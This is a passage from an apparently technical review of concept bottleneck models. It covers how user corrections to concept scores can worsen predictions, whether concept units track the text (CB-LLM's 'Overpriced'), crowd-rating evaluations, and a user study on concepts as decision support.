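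For summaries, the main evidence comes from Berthon and van der Schaar, who hid an arithmetic operation from the encoder and then added a sentence about it, such as "The student has mastered addition except in the event of misconceptions." Accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. If the whole gain came from the roughly one quarter of questions that involve the hidden operation, accuracy on those questions rose by about 17 points, so the decoder clearly used the sentence. Adding a false sentence would have been a useful comparison, because it should have lowered accuracy.

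In another experiment, they gave the system two of each pupil's misconceptions during training, then tested it without these hints. When the encoder received the hints along with the pupil's answers, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.0%. When the hints went straight into the summary, accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 79.9%, probably because training does little to reward the encoder for finding a misconception that is already there. A teacher's edits can therefore improve the predictions for one pupil without doing much to improve how the encoder summarizes other pupils.

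### Correct changes that make the prediction worse

A user who checks a prediction will probably correct two or three concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues studied what happens in between, when some scores are right and others are still wrong. If $R_S$ is the model's average loss after someone corrects the set of concepts $S$, the harm from those corrections is

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

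where $R_\varnothing$ is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that correct information made the predictions worse.

This can happen when the rest of the model has learned to compensate for a score's usual mistakes. Suppose the restaurant model treats sarcastic praise as real and scores service +1 instead of −1, but also has a side channel that detects the sarcasm and subtracts 1.6 stars. For a two-star review with no other opinions, the prediction is 3 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 2.2. If a user corrects the service score to −1, the side channel still subtracts 1.6, so the model counts the bad service twice and predicts 3 − 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.6.

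Partial corrections can also make predictions worse in models without a side channel. Suppose a diner hated the food, liked the service and gave two stars, but the model scores the food as positive and the service as negative. It predicts 3 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 3.4. Correcting only the service score raises the prediction to 5.0, further from the diner's rating, because the two errors had partly cancelled out. Correcting the food score as well lowers it to 2.6, which is closer to the diner's rating than the original prediction.

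Verghese and colleagues measured averages rather than single reviews like these. Their first experiment used synthetic data with five known concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones that also affected the label. They could test all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 orders of correcting them. With ordinary training, 84% of the orders reached a point where the corrections did harm. Correcting all five concepts did more harm when the label depended more on the hidden ones.

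The second experiment used bird photographs, with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, three models trained on each set, and 512 random orders of correction. The first model had ordinary training. The second also had a loss on its predictions with every concept corrected, which Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed to keep leakage benign. This loss reduced the average harm once every concept was corrected from 0.0198 to −0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a point where the model did worse than with no corrections.

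The third model had an additional loss,

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after the corrections in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if the next correction helps or changes nothing. The method also prevents this loss from altering the concept scores, so the model can reduce the penalty only by changing its side channel or its label predictor. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst harm along a path fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% for all three models.

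The high percentages overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful if it has even one slightly harmful point among its 50 corrections. Nobody has repeated the experiment on text, but the conditions that cause the harm are common there. Concept sets for text are usually incomplete, and a language model's mistakes on different concepts often have the same source.

### What "Overpriced" responded to

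Sun and colleagues tested CB-LLM by removing a concept from the model for Yelp reviews. They switched off the unit for "Overpriced", arguing that the concept is subjective and varies from place to place. In one review, a diner loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model had classified the review as negative. Without "Overpriced", the concepts "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" dominated, and the prediction became positive.

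Across the test set, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Sun and colleagues then used a separate language model to check whether each of these reviews implied that something was overpriced, and found strong support in 2,162 of them (79%). When they removed "Unappetizing food" instead, 370 predictions changed, and the same check supported the concept in 313 of them (85%).

The other 564 reviews in the first test may have made the unit respond to something else, such as poor quality or a generally angry tone. The checking model also makes mistakes in both directions. If it recognises a share $s$ of the reviews that do complain about prices and wrongly flags a share $a$ of those that don't, the true share $p$ satisfies

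$$0.79 = s\,p + a\,(1-p).$$

The true share is 85% if $s = 0.90$ and $a = 0.15$, but 67% if $s = 0.98$ and $a = 0.40$. People could estimate both error rates by reading a few hundred of the reviews.

A more serious gap is the lack of a baseline for the 79%. Many unhappy customers complain about prices, so the checking model might also find overpricing in many of the negative reviews whose predictions didn't change. If it found overpricing in 70% of those reviews, the 79% would be weak evidence that the unit detects overpricing, but if it found it in only 20%, the evidence would be strong.

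The removal also made the model less accurate. The RoBERTa version of CB-LLM had classified about 98.1% of the 38,000 test reviews correctly, leaving about 740 errors. If Sun and colleagues used that version, at least 1,980 of the 2,726 changes made a correct prediction wrong. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to judge quality apart from price, but the model no longer predicts what the reviewer thought. It also still takes some account of prices, because related concepts such as "Excessive fees" remain in the set.

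### Whether the score follows the text

Removing "Overpriced" raises two questions. The first is whether the prediction depends on the concept's score, which a linear label predictor without a side channel guarantees. The second is whether the score reflects the text, and answering it requires changing the text rather than the scores.

CB-LLM's predictions depend on its concept scores, but those scores may not always reflect the text. Sun and colleagues show explanations for three randomly chosen film reviews. One review praises a "very witty take on change, risk and romance", and the concepts that contributed most to the prediction include a diverse ensemble cast and stylish costumes, neither of which the review mentions. Another complains of a lack of passion and uniqueness, but its explanation includes bad voice-over narration and excessive runtime, which are also absent from the review.

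CEBaB's pairs of original and edited restaurant reviews make it possible to test this systematically, by scoring both versions and comparing the change in each score with the change in the human labels. Here are invented results for an edit that turns praise for the food into a complaint, using the restaurant model's weights:

| | Change in food score | Change in service score | Change in atmosphere score | Change in predicted stars |
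|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that follow the text | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Scores that follow the tone | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.5 |

The two models' predictions change by almost the same amount, so their accuracy would hardly differ. Their concept scores do differ, because in the second model a complaint about the food also lowers the scores for service and atmosphere.

Two comparisons make this test fairer. An edit can unintentionally change another aspect, so any change in the human label for service should be subtracted from the change in the model's service score before the remainder counts as spillover. Some scores also shift whenever the wording changes, and a paraphrase that keeps every opinion the same measures the size of that shift. CEBaB's star ratings also allow a check of the whole model. If the model adds 2.4 stars when the food goes from negative to positive, but people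 added 1.84, it gives food too much weight even if its concept scores are perfect.

For subjects other than restaurants, a language model could write the edits. It should preferably be a different model from the one that scores the concepts, because the same model might write complaints in the form it recognises most easily. People would also need to check a sample of the edits, because if an edit failed to change the concept, the score would appear to be wrong.

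### What people's ratings measure

Sun and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge CB-LLM. In the first task, workers saw a concept's name with the five texts that activated its unit most, and rated how well they matched from 1 to 5:

| | Film reviews | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Baseline | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

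The survey is useful evidence about whether scores match their concepts' names, but only in the best cases, because it covered the five most strongly activated concepts per dataset, out of 208 to 476. Three workers rated each concept, so each dataset's figure is based on at most 15 ratings.

The baseline is also unclear. The paper's main text describes it as a bottleneck model whose concepts Llama 3 labelled, while the appendix describes texts picked at random. If the appendix is right, the film-review units matched their names no better than random texts did. Some of the examples fit that reading. The five texts that most activated "Clever and unexpected humor" include a complaint about jokes that rely on "knees in the crotch, elbows in the face".

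In the second task, workers saw a text with explanations from two models and chose the better explanation. They chose CB-LLM's more often than the baseline's. Sun and colleagues call this "contribution faithfulness", but the choice mostly measures plausibility, because workers could not see what either prediction depended on.

A worker can answer the survey's sample question without reading the review. Both models predict "negative". One explanation lists poor customer service, rude staff and three other complaints, while the other includes excellent odour removal, competitive interest rates and a clean ambiance. The worker can pick the first because all its reasons agree with the prediction. CB-LLM's corrected training targets encourage this kind of agreement. If a negative review praised the pasta, an explanation that mentioned this might be more accurate, but workers might still prefer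 the other one.

De Santis and colleagues also ran a user study, in which people found LICEM easier to interpret than two earlier designs. Ease of interpretation affects whether people will use the explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

### Whether concepts help people decide

A more demanding test is whether people make better decisions with the concepts than without them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments. After exclusions, the first had 363 participants, who judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the second had 342, who sorted photographs of sparrows into two species.

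Each participant classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The researchers chose eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong. They assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no help, the model's predicted label, the label with six concepts marked as detected or not, or the same display with concepts that participants could switch on and off to see how the prediction changed. The concepts for emails included time pressure, a request to reply and an "operational tone", while those for birds were visible features such as a striped chest.

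| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

For emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. When the model was wrong, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them classified 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This is the best evidence in the email experiment that concepts help people notice a mistake, though the result was only just statistically significant.

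For birds, both concept displays clearly beat no help, while the label alone did not. But neither display was reliably better than the label for the full group. A difference appeared only after the researchers left out the 30 of 86 participants who never changed a concept. The rest reached 86%, compared with 79% for the label alone. People who use the controls may be more careful, which would favour the adjustable display in this comparison. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, which suggests that carefulness isn't the whole explanation.

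The two experiments differed most in how people used the controls. With emails, participants changed 22% of the concepts that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 9% of those that agreed. With birds, the figures were 33% and 5%. Most concepts agreed with the labels, so even a low rate of unnecessary changes adds up. From the average number of changes per person, about seven for emails and ten for birds, one can estimate how many were corrections:

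| Per participant, out of 60 concept values | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values corrected | 2 to 3 | about 8 |
| Right values made wrong | 4 to 5 | about 2 |

These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded percentages and assume that each change was to a different concept. They would explain why accuracy was higher on bird items where participants changed a concept (88%) than on those where they didn't (79%), but about the same for emails (82% and 83%). A curve of corrections assumes that users make only correct changes and eventually make all of them. The email participants made some wrong changes and missed some needed ones, although some of the changes counted as wrong may have been reasonable disagreements about what counts as an operational tone.

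Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and are willing to adjust them. The results fit this conclusion, but the bird task was both less familiar than the email task and based on clearer concepts, so we can't tell from two experiments which difference mattered. Testing an email task with more concrete concepts, such as "asks for a password", would help separate the two.

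Overall trust in the model was about the same with and without concepts. However, people who adjusted concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the label. The researchers suggest that seeing wrongly detected concepts undermined their trust. This may be reasonable, since the model was right on 80% of the items and people with no help were right on about 75%.
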